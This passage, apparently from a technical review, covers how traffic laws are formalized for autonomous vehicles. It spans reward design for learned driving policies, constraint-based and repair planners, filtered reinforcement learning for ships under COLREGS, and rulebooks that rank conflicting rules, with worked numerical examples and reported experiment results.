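The lower ρ also applies to leaving the road, so near an obstacle the agent incurs only a tenth of the usual penalty for driving on the pavement. An exception to the ban on crossing a solid line doesn't permit this. In a real car, the perception system would have to trigger the reduction in ρ. If it mistook a queue at a red light for a blocked lane, the agent would face a reduced penalty for overtaking the whole queue across the solid line.

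### Three rules from the Highway Code

Dagda and colleagues tested the rule checks from the UK Highway Code on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that receives images and text and outputs driving commands. They started from an open model with two billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-2B, and trained it in two phases. In the first, it learned to copy a rule-based driving program on about 20,000 images from CARLA. The second phase used reinforcement learning:

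1. For each image, the program samples four candidate actions close to the one that the model predicts.
2. A separate vision-language model, which training doesn't change, answers questions about the scene, such as whether the road is wet or a pedestrian is waiting to cross.
3. A logic program works out which rules apply and gives each candidate its +1 or −1 for every one of them.
4. The learning algorithm compares the rewards of the four candidates and makes the better ones more likely.

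Three variants of the learning algorithm reached pass rates of 97.3%, 97.4% and 97.6%. These are too close to rank, since each has a standard deviation of half a percentage point over three training runs, but all three are clearly better than the 92.9% after copying alone.

The improvement varied widely between rules. On a scale from −1 (always broken) to 1 (always kept), the score for safe speed rose from 0.92 to 1. The score for giving priority to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users rose from −1 to 1 with the best variant and to 0.88 with the other two. The score for following distance rose only from 0.75 to 0.80.

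A model that never yielded to a pedestrian had a pass rate of almost 93% because few situations in the test set required yielding. The model failed all of them, yet only about 7% of its results were failures of any kind, so these situations made up at most about 7% of the total.

The priority check is easy to pass because it requires the car to begin slowing down but doesn't test whether it stops in time. The best variant braked in 38.7% of straight driving, compared with about 30% for the others, and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 10%. More frequent braking would raise the priority score even if the model had not learned to recognize when it must yield. The model outputs steering and a throttle value between 0 and 1, so "braking" here presumably means a low throttle value.

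Dagda and colleagues retrained the best variant three times, each time leaving one rule out of the reward, to find out what the agent learned from each rule.

| Rules in the reward | Priority violations | Speed violations | Distance violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Without priority | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Without speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Without distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

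They conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it covers. The distance column supports this, but the priority column doesn't. Leaving out the speed rule or the distance rule worsened yielding almost as much as leaving out the priority rule. All three rules reward slowing down, so any of them may help a policy pass a check that only tests whether braking has started.

Following distance hardly improved, which the team attributes to its dependence on the vehicle ahead, traffic lights and the road surface. The form of the reward probably contributes too. Braking at 4 m/s² for one second lengthens the gap by only 2 m compared with not braking, so a car that is 5 m too close breaks the rule over that second whichever of the four sampled actions it takes. All four get −1 for distance, and because the algorithm only compares them with each other, the distance rule gives no guidance in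 that situation. A robustness score would rank them by how far each still fell short of the required distance.

The penalty for departing from the driving program has a weight of 1. With three applicable rules, complying with one more adds 0.68 points, the difference between the scores of 0.37 and 1.05 in the earlier example. The penalty is the square of the difference from the program's action, so a throttle change that achieves this raises the total reward if it is smaller than √0.68 = 0.83 of the full range. With a weight of 3, the limit would be 0.48. At the current weight, the rules outweigh the penalty in most conflicts. On icy roads, for example, the driving program often went faster than the encoded rule allows. The copy complied with the rule in 43.6% of those cases, and after reinforcement learning the model complied in all of them.

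The test has two weaknesses. It uses the same checks as the training, so a pedestrian whom the vision model overlooks never triggers the priority rule. It is also offline, so the driving model predicts its next five actions for recorded images, and those actions don't affect what happens next. The test therefore doesn't penalize braking too often, which on a road would make the car late or hold up the traffic behind it.

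### Tests in which the agent drives

*TrafficSignBench* includes a closed-loop test for 34 traffic signs, in which the agent's actions determine what it encounters next. Fine-tuning a standard planner on drives by an expert program raised its success rate from 5.9% to 72.3%, where success means both obeying the sign and reaching the destination. The fine-tuned planner obeyed the sign in 96.6% of drives, but that figure includes about a quarter of all drives in which it then missed its destination, and an offline check would have scored those drives as successes.

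That planner learned from demonstrations, without a rule-based reward. When the researchers withheld the sign's identity, the planner's success rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, so it was responding to the signs and had not simply become more cautious. The same kind of test would help show whether the Highway Code model has learned to yield or just to brake.

The largest closed-loop experiment here is *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi. It trains a policy from scratch in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, built from real recordings. With 110 steps per run, one round of runs gives about 21.6 million steps, over a thousand times the 20,000 steps per rule in the motorway experiment by Huang and colleagues. The reward uses no temporal logic:

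reward = penalty for a serious event, or else (bonus for reaching the goal + product of six scores / 110)

A serious event ends the run. The six scores cover safety, compliance and comfort. Each lies between 0 and 1, and they are multiplied together, so a score of 0.5 on one halves the reward for that step.

Multiplying the six scores requires no weights, but the designers choose how quickly each score falls, which has a similar effect. Suppose a car approaching a lower speed limit must either speed briefly or brake hard. If slight speeding lowers one score to 0.9 and hard braking lowers another to 0.5, the agent learns to speed.

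Adding a reward for obeying red lights cut violations from 3.88% to 2.03%, but the agent's scores fell in all six settings of the nuPlan planning benchmark. Stopping at red lights apparently adds little to the benchmark score, so a team that tunes its reward to nuPlan has a reason to leave the rule out.

### The numbers that remained

| Agent | Score for the rules | Other numbers that the designers chose |
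|---|---|---|
| Lane choice for model cars | −1 per broken rule and step | What counts as dense traffic, 300 steps per decision |
| Motorway agent with 16 reward terms | 0.02 × robustness | Weights for 13 other terms, changing between stages |
| Motorway value function | 10 × robustness | 8 × progress |
| Blocked lane | −1 per broken rule, times 1 or 0.1 | 60 and 10 points for finishing, speed range, two scaling factors |
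| Highway Code | Average of +1 and −1 | Bonus of 0.05, weight of 1 on copying, thresholds for weather and road |

Some of these numbers are there to make the agent drive. The model-car agent shows what can happen without such an incentive. Traffic codes rarely require anyone to make progress or reach a destination, so even a complete formalization of a statute could not supply the 8 for progress or the 60 for finishing.

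Designers add other numbers because agents have trouble learning the rules as written. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an agent whose designers first penalized it for not braking within fixed distances of red lights and pedestrian crossings. When this didn't work, they replaced the distances with a virtual vehicle ahead, which makes stopping at a light similar to stopping behind a car. They tuned the rewards and penalties by experiment. For the gap to the car ahead, they used recordings of human drivers and gave the highest reward to the most common gaps. This avoids setting the gap by hand, but it also rewards tailgating where tailgating is common.

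Reward machines, which add memory to a reward, don't remove the weights either. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, STL formulas determine when the machine changes state, but the designers tuned the reward for each change by hand.

The choice of numbers would matter little if the results were insensitive to them, but the experiments give little evidence on that. Bogdoll and colleagues compared ρ = 0.1 with ρ = 1, and Dagda and colleagues removed whole rules. Neither team reports results for settings such as ρ = 0.3 or a weight of 2 on copying the expert, perhaps because training takes hours or days per setting. A short series of such runs would show whether the choice needs justification.

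In the blocked-lane case, a number most directly replaces a legal judgement. The law either allows a driver to cross the solid line or forbids it, and sets no penalty per metre. With ρ = 0.1, the agent receives a small penalty for a lawful crossing. With ρ = 1, the penalty for an unlawful crossing is ten times as large, but in the example above the 60 points for finishing still outweigh it.

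## Using the rules as constraints

A constraint is meant to stop a planner or policy from making up for a rule violation with reward earned elsewhere. Engineers can build one into a planner's search, a filter on a learned policy's actions, or a policy's training objective.

### Searching among lawful trajectories

A planner usually minimizes delay and discomfort within the limits of the steering and brakes. An engineer can add a formalized rule to those limits, so that the solver returns only trajectories that satisfy it. The usual technique is mixed-integer programming, in which binary variables indicate which part of an "or" in the rule holds.

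R_G1 can hold in four ways: the gap is safe, the other vehicle isn't in front, it isn't in the same lane, or it started to cut in less than 3 seconds ago. Over a plan of 20 time steps, these options combine in 4²⁰ ways, about a trillion, for each vehicle ahead. Solvers discard most combinations without trying them, but Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026) point out in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* that the worst case gets much harder with each added variable. To catch violations between time steps, they extend the equations of motion with variables that track the formula continuously. They demonstrated this on simulated quadrotor flight.

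A planner can also treat the violation as a cost. *Trajectory Planning with Signal Temporal Logic Costs using Deterministic Path Integral Optimization* (Halder, Homburger and colleagues, 2025) adds the robustness, multiplied by a weight γ, to the planner's other costs. This forbids nothing, so the problem always has a solution, but someone has to choose γ, and the planner can again break the rule to make more progress.

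The solver simulates many random variations of a sequence of commands and averages them, with weights that fall exponentially as the cost rises. If three variations brake at 4, 2 and 0 m/s² and have costs of 1, 2 and 4, their weights are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, and the average brakes at 3.3 m/s². The solver then repeats this around the new average with smaller variations. It doesn't need the slope of the cost, so it can use the exact minimum and maximum instead of smooth approximations.

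In a problem without traffic, the path-integral solver took 0.12 seconds to plan a path past one obstacle to a target area. A mixed-integer solver took 1.16 seconds, and its solution was about 1% better. In a harder problem, also without traffic, a vehicle with car-like steering had to visit three areas and avoid five obstacles. The path-integral solver took 25 seconds, while the mixed-integer and gradient-based solvers did not finish within an hour. The tests ran on an ordinary processor, and a graphics processor would be faster, but 25 seconds is far too slow for a car.

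Averaging can break a rule that every good sample keeps. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average may run into it. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, therefore correct the average afterwards. They use a barrier function h, built so that a trajectory satisfies the formula if h never drops below zero, and require at every step that

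h(next step) ≥ (1 − α) · h(now)

With α = 0.25, a margin of 4 m may shrink to 3 m in one step and to 2.25 m in the next, but it can't become negative. Zhao and colleagues prove that a controller that exactly enforces this condition satisfies the formula, provided that a permitted command always exists. Their real-time planner enforces an approximation, which the proof doesn't cover. Their class of formulas has no "or", and therefore no "implies", so it can't express R_G1 or R-IN1 directly. Their tests used simulated Mars rovers and a simulated quadcopter.

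### Repairing a plan that breaks a rule

Instead of building the rules into the planner, a program can check each plan while the car drives and correct it before the car carries it out. This is called runtime enforcement. *REDriver* applies it to the Chinese traffic laws formalized by Sun and colleagues. For the Munich rules, Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, insert a repair program between the planner and the controller:

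1. A monitor finds the first moment at which the plan breaks a rule.
2. A logic solver picks a way to satisfy the rule, such as one of the four for R_G1. It starts with those whose robustness is closest to zero, because they probably need the smallest change.
3. The program estimates the latest moment at which braking, accelerating or steering could still achieve this, and keeps the original plan until then.
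4. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the car can reach from there without colliding or breaking the rule. If the set is empty, the solver picks another way.
5. An optimizer chooses a smooth trajectory inside the set, and the monitor checks the result against the rule.

In step 2, the solver picks one option for the whole plan, which reduces the trillion combinations for R_G1 to four. This can exclude lawful plans that switch options, for example by keeping a safe distance and then pulling out to overtake. Lin and colleagues consider such switches uncommon over short horizons (4 seconds in their main tests), and they relax part of the requirement to allow some of the excluded plans.

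They tested the program on 150 scenarios from highD and inD in which the recorded driver broke a rule. The table gives the computing time for one example of each type, followed by the success rate.

| Method | Safe distance and speed limit | Stop sign | Priority at intersections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 127 ms, 98.5% | 88 ms, 98.9% | 193 ms, 75.0% |
| New plan, mixed-integer solver | 1,708 ms, 97.7% | 699 ms, 69.7% | 2,401 ms, 33.3% |
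| New plan, sampling-based planner | 1,408 ms, 98.4% | 218 ms, 67.0% | 1,812 ms, 32.4% |

Across all scenarios, a repair took 114 ms on average, and more than 96% of repairs took less than 200 ms. Repairs became faster as a collision came closer, because fewer states remained to search. The sampling-based planner became slower instead.

The mixed-integer solver did badly on priority partly because it accepts only simple shapes. The team had to replace the area where two paths cross with a larger polygon, which left no solution in two thirds of the cases. Some recordings start after the human driver has gone too far for any lawful trajectory to remain, so the 75% for repair is not the rate at which a car would give way.

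The team also ran the program in CARLA and on a Volkswagen van whose planner ignored the stop-line rule. The van stopped at the line for about 5 seconds instead of the required 3, because the sensor software slowed the whole computing chain. The team gives no success rate for road driving.

### Filtering the actions of a learned policy

A filter removes unlawful actions before the policy chooses one, both during training and afterwards. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) applies such a filter to a container ship. Although the result is older and concerns ships, it is the clearest example of the method because the open sea has few rules and plenty of room.

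The international collision regulations, known as COLREGS, assign roles to two motor vessels on a collision course. In a head-on encounter, both turn right. When their courses cross, or one overtakes the other, one vessel gives way and the other keeps its course and speed. If the vessel that should give way doesn't act, the other has to make a last-minute manoeuvre. The formula for a crossing in which the ego ship must give way is:

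G( persistent_crossing ⟹ F⟨0,130⟩(maneuver_crossing) ∧ F⟨60,200⟩(¬collision_possible) )

F means "eventually", and the times are in seconds. If a crossing encounter begins and lasts for the 60-second reaction time, the ship must make the prescribed turn within 130 seconds and must no longer be on a collision course at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds. Krasowski and Althoff chose these times by hand.

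A statechart, a diagram of states and the transitions between them, tracks which rule applies. Its current state determines what the policy may choose.

| State | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| No encounter | All 49 combinations of seven accelerations and seven turning rates |
| The other ship must give way | Keep course and speed |
| The ego ship must give way (crossing, head-on, overtaking) | Turns that the program has verified |
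| Emergency | The emergency manoeuvre |

A turn qualifies only if it changes the ship's course by at least 20° within 40 seconds, so that the other crew can recognize it. The program must also find a way to continue the maneuver, for up to 200 seconds in total, so that the ship ends off the collision course and never touches the other ship's outline, which the program enlarges by two ship lengths. Only the two sharpest turning rates on each side reach 20° in time, so the policy has few actions to choose from in these states.

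Krasowski and Althoff verify a turn by assuming that the other ship keeps its course and speed. To detect an emergency, they use set-based prediction, which computes every position the other ship could reach with a top speed of 10 m/s and an acceleration of up to 0.045 m/s² in any direction. Over the 180-second prediction, a ship travelling at 5 m/s could move up to 729 m to either side of its present course. If holding its course would take the ego ship into the set of reachable positions, the statechart switches to the emergency state.

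Krasowski and Althoff prove that a policy restricted in this way always follows the formalized rules. The proof assumes two motor vessels on the open sea, no fixed obstacles or shipping lanes, exact measurements of the other ship, a simplified model of the ego ship's motion, and no encounter under way at the start. The proof does not rule out collisions. The regulations require a ship to minimize the risk in an emergency but don't specify how, so the emergency manoeuvre could not be verified against them.

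The experiments compared the filtered agent with a baseline that received only a penalty for collisions and with an agent that also received a reward for following the rules. Ten copies of each were trained for three million steps. The tests used 600 constructed encounters and 49 recorded ones from the US coast.

| Agent | Constructed: reached goal | Collided | Violations per run | Recorded: reached goal | Collided | Violations per run |
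|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 83.1% | 0.41% | 0.75 |
| Rule reward | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 84.7% | 0.41% | 0.82 |
| Baseline, filter added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 78.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule reward, filter added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 82.4% | 0% | 0 |
| Filter during training and testing | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 78.2% | 0% | 0 |

On the constructed encounters, the filtered agent reached its goal 4.4 percentage points less often than the rule-reward agent, and its runs averaged 647 seconds instead of 544. Adding the filter only after training roughly halved how often agents reached their goal. Krasowski and Althoff suspect that the filter took these agents into situations they had hardly practised. The recorded encounters were milder, so the filter made less difference there. The 0.41% collision rate on them represents only two collisions in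 490 runs.

The rule reward came from an earlier study of ships rather than from the formulas, and it penalizes closeness to the other vessel, depending on its direction and speed. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty for closeness does not produce compliance, but it doesn't test robustness as a reward.

The filtered agent also trained with a composite reward, which included the same closeness penalty, 50 points for arriving and −40 for stopping. With the filter in place, these weights only affect the choice among permitted actions, so a badly chosen weight can delay the ship but can't make it break an encoded rule.

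### Limiting the violation rate during training

Krasowski and Althoff point out that most methods for safe reinforcement learning constrain the learning only softly. Constrained reinforcement learning is one of these. It maximizes the return R on condition that the average number of violations per drive, V, stays below a limit d. In a common version, the policy trains on

R − λ · (V − d)

and the program regularly updates the multiplier λ:

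λ ← max( 0, λ + η · (V − d) )

The step size η determines how fast λ changes. The multiplier rises when the policy breaks the rule more often than the limit allows and falls when it breaks the rule less often. λ serves the same purpose as the weight w in the example of the two drives, but nobody has to guess its value.

In that example, each second of delay lost 0.05 points. Suppose every drive meets one red light, and the wait is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80 seconds. The best policy runs the light whenever waiting would lose more than λ points, which is when the wait is longer than 20λ seconds. It therefore runs a fraction 1 − λ/4 of the lights.

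| Limit on lights run | Multiplier at which this happens | Waits that the policy skips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | Over 72 s |
| 1% | 3.96 | Over 79.2 s |
| 0.1% | 3.996 | Over 79.9 s |

Training computes the 3.96, but a person chose the 1% limit, which doesn't come from the traffic code because the code permits no red-light violations. With a limit of zero, V − d is never negative, so λ can never fall, and violations during early training may push it so high that staying parked becomes the best policy again.

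Because the limit applies to an average, the policy can use its allowed violations where they save the most time, which here is at the longest lights. The limit is also looser when it counts drives that never meet a red light. If only one drive in ten meets one, a limit of 1% of all drives allows the policy to run a tenth of the red lights it meets.

Still, I think a limit is easier to defend than a weight. An engineer can compare the limit with how often people break the same rule, and a regulator could set it.

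### When no lawful trajectory exists

A hard constraint can leave the planner without any plan. Suppose the ego vehicle follows a car at 30 m/s with a gap of 11.2 m, just above the 11.1 m that R_G1 requires with the published values. If the car ahead slows to 29 m/s, the required gap becomes 14.0 m and the ego vehicle breaks the rule. Because "always" includes the present moment, no plan starting from this state can satisfy the formula. A solver that accepts only trajectories satisfying the rule then returns no plan, even though the ego vehicle urgently needs one to restore the gap.

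Halder and colleagues, in their paper on minimum-violation planning, list three reasons why a lawful trajectory may not exist: other road users break the rules, the formalized rules are too strict, or the planner's assumptions are wrong. They describe a chain of fallbacks:

1. The ordinary planner looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule.
2. If it fails, a repair program tries to correct the plan.
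3. If that fails too, a minimum-violation planner keeps the violation of the most important rule as small as possible, then that of the next most important, and so on.
4. A safety operator or an automated check approves the resulting plan or rejects it.
5. If the plan is rejected, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

Approval by a person works when a car is waiting behind a broken-down vehicle, but it is too slow when a gap has just become too short, so that case needs the automated check. The fail-safe manoeuvre may itself break a rule. For instance, stopping in the lane on an otherwise empty motorway violates R_I1.

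It can also be hard to tell whether a lawful trajectory exists. A sampling-based planner that finds none may have tried too few samples. In one of the priority examples, 270 samples contained no lawful plan, and the planner needed 5,508 to find one. A failed repair doesn't prove that no lawful trajectory exists either, because the repair program doesn't consider every plan that switches between ways of satisfying a rule.

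Similarly, the ship's filter can only provide a verified turn if it detects the encounter early enough, so Krasowski and Althoff tuned the parameters of the rules by hand. They leave proving that the rules can always be satisfied to future work. The guarantee covers only two ships because, with a third, the regulations may require the ego ship to hold its course for one vessel and turn for the other, and they don't specify which duty comes first.

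### What a guarantee covers

A guarantee of compliance depends on what the program assumes about other road users. In the CARLA tests, the repair program assumed that every other vehicle would keep its current acceleration. If the car ahead brakes harder than assumed, a plan that passed the check can still break the safe-distance rule.

Set-based prediction makes weaker assumptions, but it needs a lot of space. A car travelling at 14 m/s that may brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 4 m/s² could be anywhere from 12 to 60 m further ahead after 3 seconds. An ego vehicle that had to stay clear of that whole stretch for every approaching car would hardly ever enter a busy junction. On the open sea, a ship usually has room to stay clear of an area hundreds of metres long.

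The guarantee also covers only the rules as the designers encoded them. COLREGS require a safe speed, but the ship always satisfies the formalized version, even in fog, because its model can't exceed 9.5 m/s. Similarly, a repair program that enforces R_G1 with the published values would accept the 11.2 m gap that can get a human driver banned from driving.

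## Rules that conflict, legal exceptions and priorities

A van is parked in the ego vehicle's lane on a street with one lane in each direction and a solid line between them. The ego vehicle can wait, which delays everyone behind it; squeeze past within its own lane, which leaves too little room beside the van; or drive around the van, which breaks the ban on crossing the line.

An engineer can write an exception into a traffic rule, so that crossing a lane line to pass an obstacle, for example, no longer counts as a violation. Or the engineer can instead leave the rules unchanged and rank them, so that the planner breaks the lower-ranked rule when two conflict.

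### Writing the exception into the formula

Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, work through the case of a driver who is waiting at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind. They start from a formula for stopping at red:

G( at_intersection(ego) ∧ at_traffic_light(ego, red) ⟹ in_front(stop_line, ego) ∧ stop(ego) )

They then add an alternative to the duty, using ∨, the sign for "or":

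G( at_intersection(ego) ∧ at_traffic_light(ego, red) ⟹ ( in_front(stop_line, ego) ∧ stop(ego) ) ∨ ( behind(priority_vehicle, ego) ∧ cross_stop_line(ego) ) )

A car that crosses the line on red to let the ambulance through now satisfies the rule. Manas and Paschke tested this on CommonRoad scenarios that they edited by hand, because recorded traffic rarely contains such situations. In one edited version, the ego vehicle stays put behind the line and the ambulance hits it. They classify this as a violation because the driver has to give way, but the formula still holds because standing still behind the line satisfies the first half of the "or". Since the "or" permits crossing without requiring it, the duty to make way needs a separate formula.

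The formula is also briefly too strict. A car that pulls away from a standstill half a metre before the line is neither stopped nor across it, so it violates the formula until it crosses. The monitor checks once per second and could easily miss this.

For the van, a similar rule might allow the ego vehicle to be across the solid line only while its lane is blocked and the oncoming lane is clear. This works only if the law grants such an exception and the software can recognize a blocked lane. Manas and Paschke assume that the software detects exceptional situations correctly, and the blocked-lane learning experiment relied on the same assumption.

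A written exception has the advantage of leaving the rule unchanged in all other situations. The ban on crossing the line, for example, still applies wherever no vehicle blocks the lane. But someone has to think of each exception in advance.

### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the ranking method they used at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving taxis. In a rulebook, a rule is a function that assigns a number to every possible outcome. Zero means full compliance, and larger numbers mean worse violations, so the designer has to decide how to measure a violation as well as what counts as one. For a speed limit, they advise against a score that is 1 whenever the car exceeds the limit, because a car that has to speed for a second would score no worse if it sped for a minute. They suggest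 using the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess.

The rules have a priority order, which may be incomplete. Two rules can have equal rank, or the designer can leave open which one matters more. Mathematicians call such an order a pre-order. It determines how to compare two outcomes:

Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, y breaks some higher-ranked rule more badly than x does.

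If every pair of rules is ranked, the order is lexicographic, meaning the planner compares two outcomes on the highest rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. If some rules are not ranked against each other, some outcomes are not comparable. Suppose clearance and lane keeping both outrank route length, but the designer hasn't ranked clearance against lane keeping. Then squeezing past the van is neither better nor worse than crossing the line, and the planner may do either.

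Under a rulebook, no request counts as impossible, so a planner can look for the least bad outcome even when hard constraints would leave it without a plan.

Censi and colleagues also prove that a designer can rank two rules that had no ranking between them, merge rules of equal rank into one score, or add a new rule at the bottom of a rulebook without reversing any earlier verdict. This would let a country start from an international rulebook and fill in its own details. The guarantee does not cover a new law that belongs near the top, because such a law can overturn earlier verdicts.

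### The same three plans with an order and with weights

Suppose the ego vehicle can pass the van without leaving its own lane, but with a gap of only 0.4 m. To leave a gap of 1 m, the ego vehicle has to cross the line by 0.6 m. The van will drive off in 60 seconds. The rules, in order of priority, are to leave 1 m of clearance, to not cross the line, and to avoid delay.

| Plan | Clearance missing | Distance over the line | Delay |
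|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 m | 0 m | 60 s |
| Squeeze past | 0.6 m | 0 m | 2 s |
| Cross the line | 0 m | 0.6 m | 5 s |

Lexicographic ordering ranks squeezing past last because it is the only plan that breaks the clearance rule. Waiting and crossing the line both satisfy that rule, and waiting ranks first because it does not cross the line. The comparison ends before it reaches delay, so the ego vehicle would wait even if the van stayed all day.

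The best option under a weighted sum depends on the weights. In the table, each option gets 200 points per metre of missing clearance and 1 point per second of delay, and the lowest total is best.

| Plan | 50 points per metre over the line | 100 points per metre | 100 points per metre, van stays 180 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60 | **60** | 180 |
| Squeeze past | 122 | 122 | 122 |
| Cross the line | **35** | 65 | **65** |

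With 100 points per metre, the sum agrees with the lexicographic order as long as the van leaves within 65 seconds. If the van stays for three minutes, waiting goes from the best option to the worst under the sum.

Ranking delay above the solid-line rule would make the ego vehicle cross at once, but the ranking would apply on every road, so a car stuck behind a slightly slower one could also cross a solid line to save a few seconds. The written exception avoids this by keeping the line ranked above delay. If crossing to pass a blocked lane counts as no violation, waiting and crossing also tie on the line rule, and the ego vehicle crosses because that gives the shorter delay.

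### Computing a lexicographic plan

The standard method solves one optimization problem per rule. The planner minimizes the violation of the highest-priority rule, fixes that result as a constraint, minimizes the violation of the next rule, and so on. For the van, waiting and crossing are both still options after the first problem, and only waiting is left after the second. With twelve rules, the planner solves up to twelve problems, each with more constraints than the one before.

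Halder and colleagues replace the series with a single problem, using weights that reproduce the order exactly. Such weights exist when violations come in steps and have an upper limit. If violations can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no weight is large enough to make every tiny difference on a high rule outweigh a large one on a low rule. In the van example, suppose the planner measures distances in steps of 0.1 m, no plan goes more than 2 m over the line, and no delay exceeds 600 seconds. If each second of delay counts as one point, one step over the line must outweigh 600 seconds, so the line rule needs a weight of more than 6,000 points per metre. One step of missing clearance must outweigh 2 m over the line plus 600 seconds, so clearance needs more than 126,000 points per metre.

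Halder and colleagues sort each violation into numbered levels and then compute the weights as powers of two. In their example of the broken-down vehicle, collision avoidance ranks first, progress second and lane keeping third. Collision has one violation level, progress has six and lane keeping has three, so the program needs one, three and two binary digits to store them. The cost of a trajectory is

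32 · collision level + 4 · progress level + lane level

A trajectory that overtakes and returns to its lane has levels 0, 1 and 1 and a cost of 5. One that overtakes and stays out of its lane has levels 0, 1 and 3 and a cost of 7. A trajectory that keeps to its lane but makes little progress has a cost of 20, and one that collides has a cost of 48. The lower two rules can add at most 4 · 6 + 3 = 27, which is less than the 32 that a collision adds, so good progress and lane keeping can never make up for a collision.

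Nobody has to tune these weights, because they follow from the number of violation levels, but they get large. For twelve ranked rules, where the top two have one violation level each and the others have 31, the highest weight is 2⁵¹, or about two quadrillion.

On 1,750 CommonRoad scenarios, this planner took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the rule-by-rule method. The rule-by-rule method also failed to find any plan in 51.3% of the scenarios, because it had to discard every sampled trajectory that didn't match the earlier results. Where it succeeded, its plans were about as good as the faster planner's. The faster planner is still too slow for its time step of 0.2 seconds, at least on the workstation processor used in the test.

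### A real-time planner with spaced weights

Hajieghrary and colleagues get below a tenth of a second by giving up the exact order. Their evaluator, the program that scored the replayed human drives, has 25 rules on nine priority levels. The planner itself is simpler. It contains nine families of rules in four tiers, and it adds up the squared violations with these weights:

| Tier | Weight | Rule families |
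|---|---|---|
| Safety | 100,000,000 | Collision, road boundary |
| Regulation | 100,000 | Speed limit, traffic lights, route |
| Comfort | 100 | Braking, jerk, lateral acceleration |
| Efficiency | 1 | Distance to other vehicles |

The weights heavily penalize giving up safety for comfort. Braking 2 m/s² harder than the comfort limit adds a penalty of 100 × 2² = 400 points, the same as going 2 mm past the road margin. Still, a large enough gain on a lower tier can outweigh a loss on a higher one, and Hajieghrary and colleagues state that the planner doesn't guarantee lexicographic priority.

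The planner took 28 milliseconds in the median case and 104 at most, with a limit of 90 milliseconds on the solver's computing time. On the 16 safety and regulatory rules that don't depend on the recorded path, it complied in 93.6% of time steps, practically the same as the human drives. Two simpler planners reached 91.8% and 91.5%. The planner complied less often than the human drives on some rules, by 2.9 percentage points on the rule against driving onto non-traversable surfaces and by 2.3 points on the speed limit. Both differences came mostly from the hardest scenes.

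The team also tested whether the ranking matters by setting all four weights to the same value. The shortfall against the human drives grew from 0.04 to 0.91 points with every weight at 10,000, and to 1.03 with every weight at the highest value. Making every rule equally strict therefore worked less well than ranking them. The differences are only about one point, but they are consistent with the results on a subset of 40 scenes, where compliance rose steadily as the team spaced the weights further apart.

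The planner's tiers don't match the evaluator's priority levels. The evaluator places following distance on level 3, above comfort on levels 0 and 1, while the planner places distance to other vehicles in its lowest tier. It does so because its formula measures the distance to vehicles in every direction, including those beside the car, and a high weight would make the car move away from all of them. Twelve of the evaluator's rules, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crosswalks, also have no term in the planner. A published rulebook therefore doesn't necessarily describe how the car chooses its actions.

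### Tiny breaches of high rules

In a strict order, a tiny breach of a high rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. If the ego vehicle can cross the line but would pass the van with a gap of 0.99 m, one centimetre less than required, it waits, however long the delay. In a two-rule example from Halder and colleagues, a trajectory that violates the higher rule by 3.005 and the lower rule by 100 ranks above one with violations of 3.006 and 2, although the difference is negligible on the higher rule and huge on the lower one.

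Their levels are meant to solve both this problem and the computational one. If 3.005 and 3.006 fall into the same level, the trajectories tie on the higher-priority rule and the lower-priority one decides between them. They argue that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h or by 1 km/h may be practically equivalent, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is much worse.

This helps only in part, because two violations just on either side of a boundary between levels still count as different. The problem also remains at zero, since level 0 contains only trajectories without any violation. Clearance that is one centimetre short is level 1, so the ego vehicle would still wait behind the van. A designer could require 0.95 m instead, but the same problem would then arise at 0.94 m.

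Halder and colleagues ran 10,000 artificial scenarios with eight conflicting rules and found that finer levels brought the result closer to the strict lexicographic one. The designer has to choose a width between levels so fine that millimetres matter and levels so wide that lower rules often decide. The level boundaries are thresholds like those in the predicates, and Halder and colleagues tuned them by hand because the rules involve such different quantities.

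Squared penalties, as in the real-time planner, handle small breaches more smoothly, since halving a violation divides its penalty by four and a very small violation adds almost no penalty. For the same reason, the planner's solutions fall slightly short of full compliance even on its safety tier. The designer can also give rules equal rank. If clearance and the solid line share a rank, their violations can be added with weights, and a centimetre of one can no longer outweigh a metre of the other. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues merged two rules on turning and lane changes near a junction in this way, and the path changed with the weight they chose. This approach needs weights again, but only between rules that the designer considers about equally important.

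Uncertainty makes the problem worse, because hardly any manoeuvre has a collision risk of exactly zero. If the planner ranks plans by collision probability first, a plan with a risk of 0.0010% beats one with 0.0011%, however badly it violates the other rules. The planner still has to account for risk, because an oncoming driver may turn off or go straight. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes. *Efficient Hybrid Hard--Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026) combines hard and soft STL rules when there are several possible predictions.

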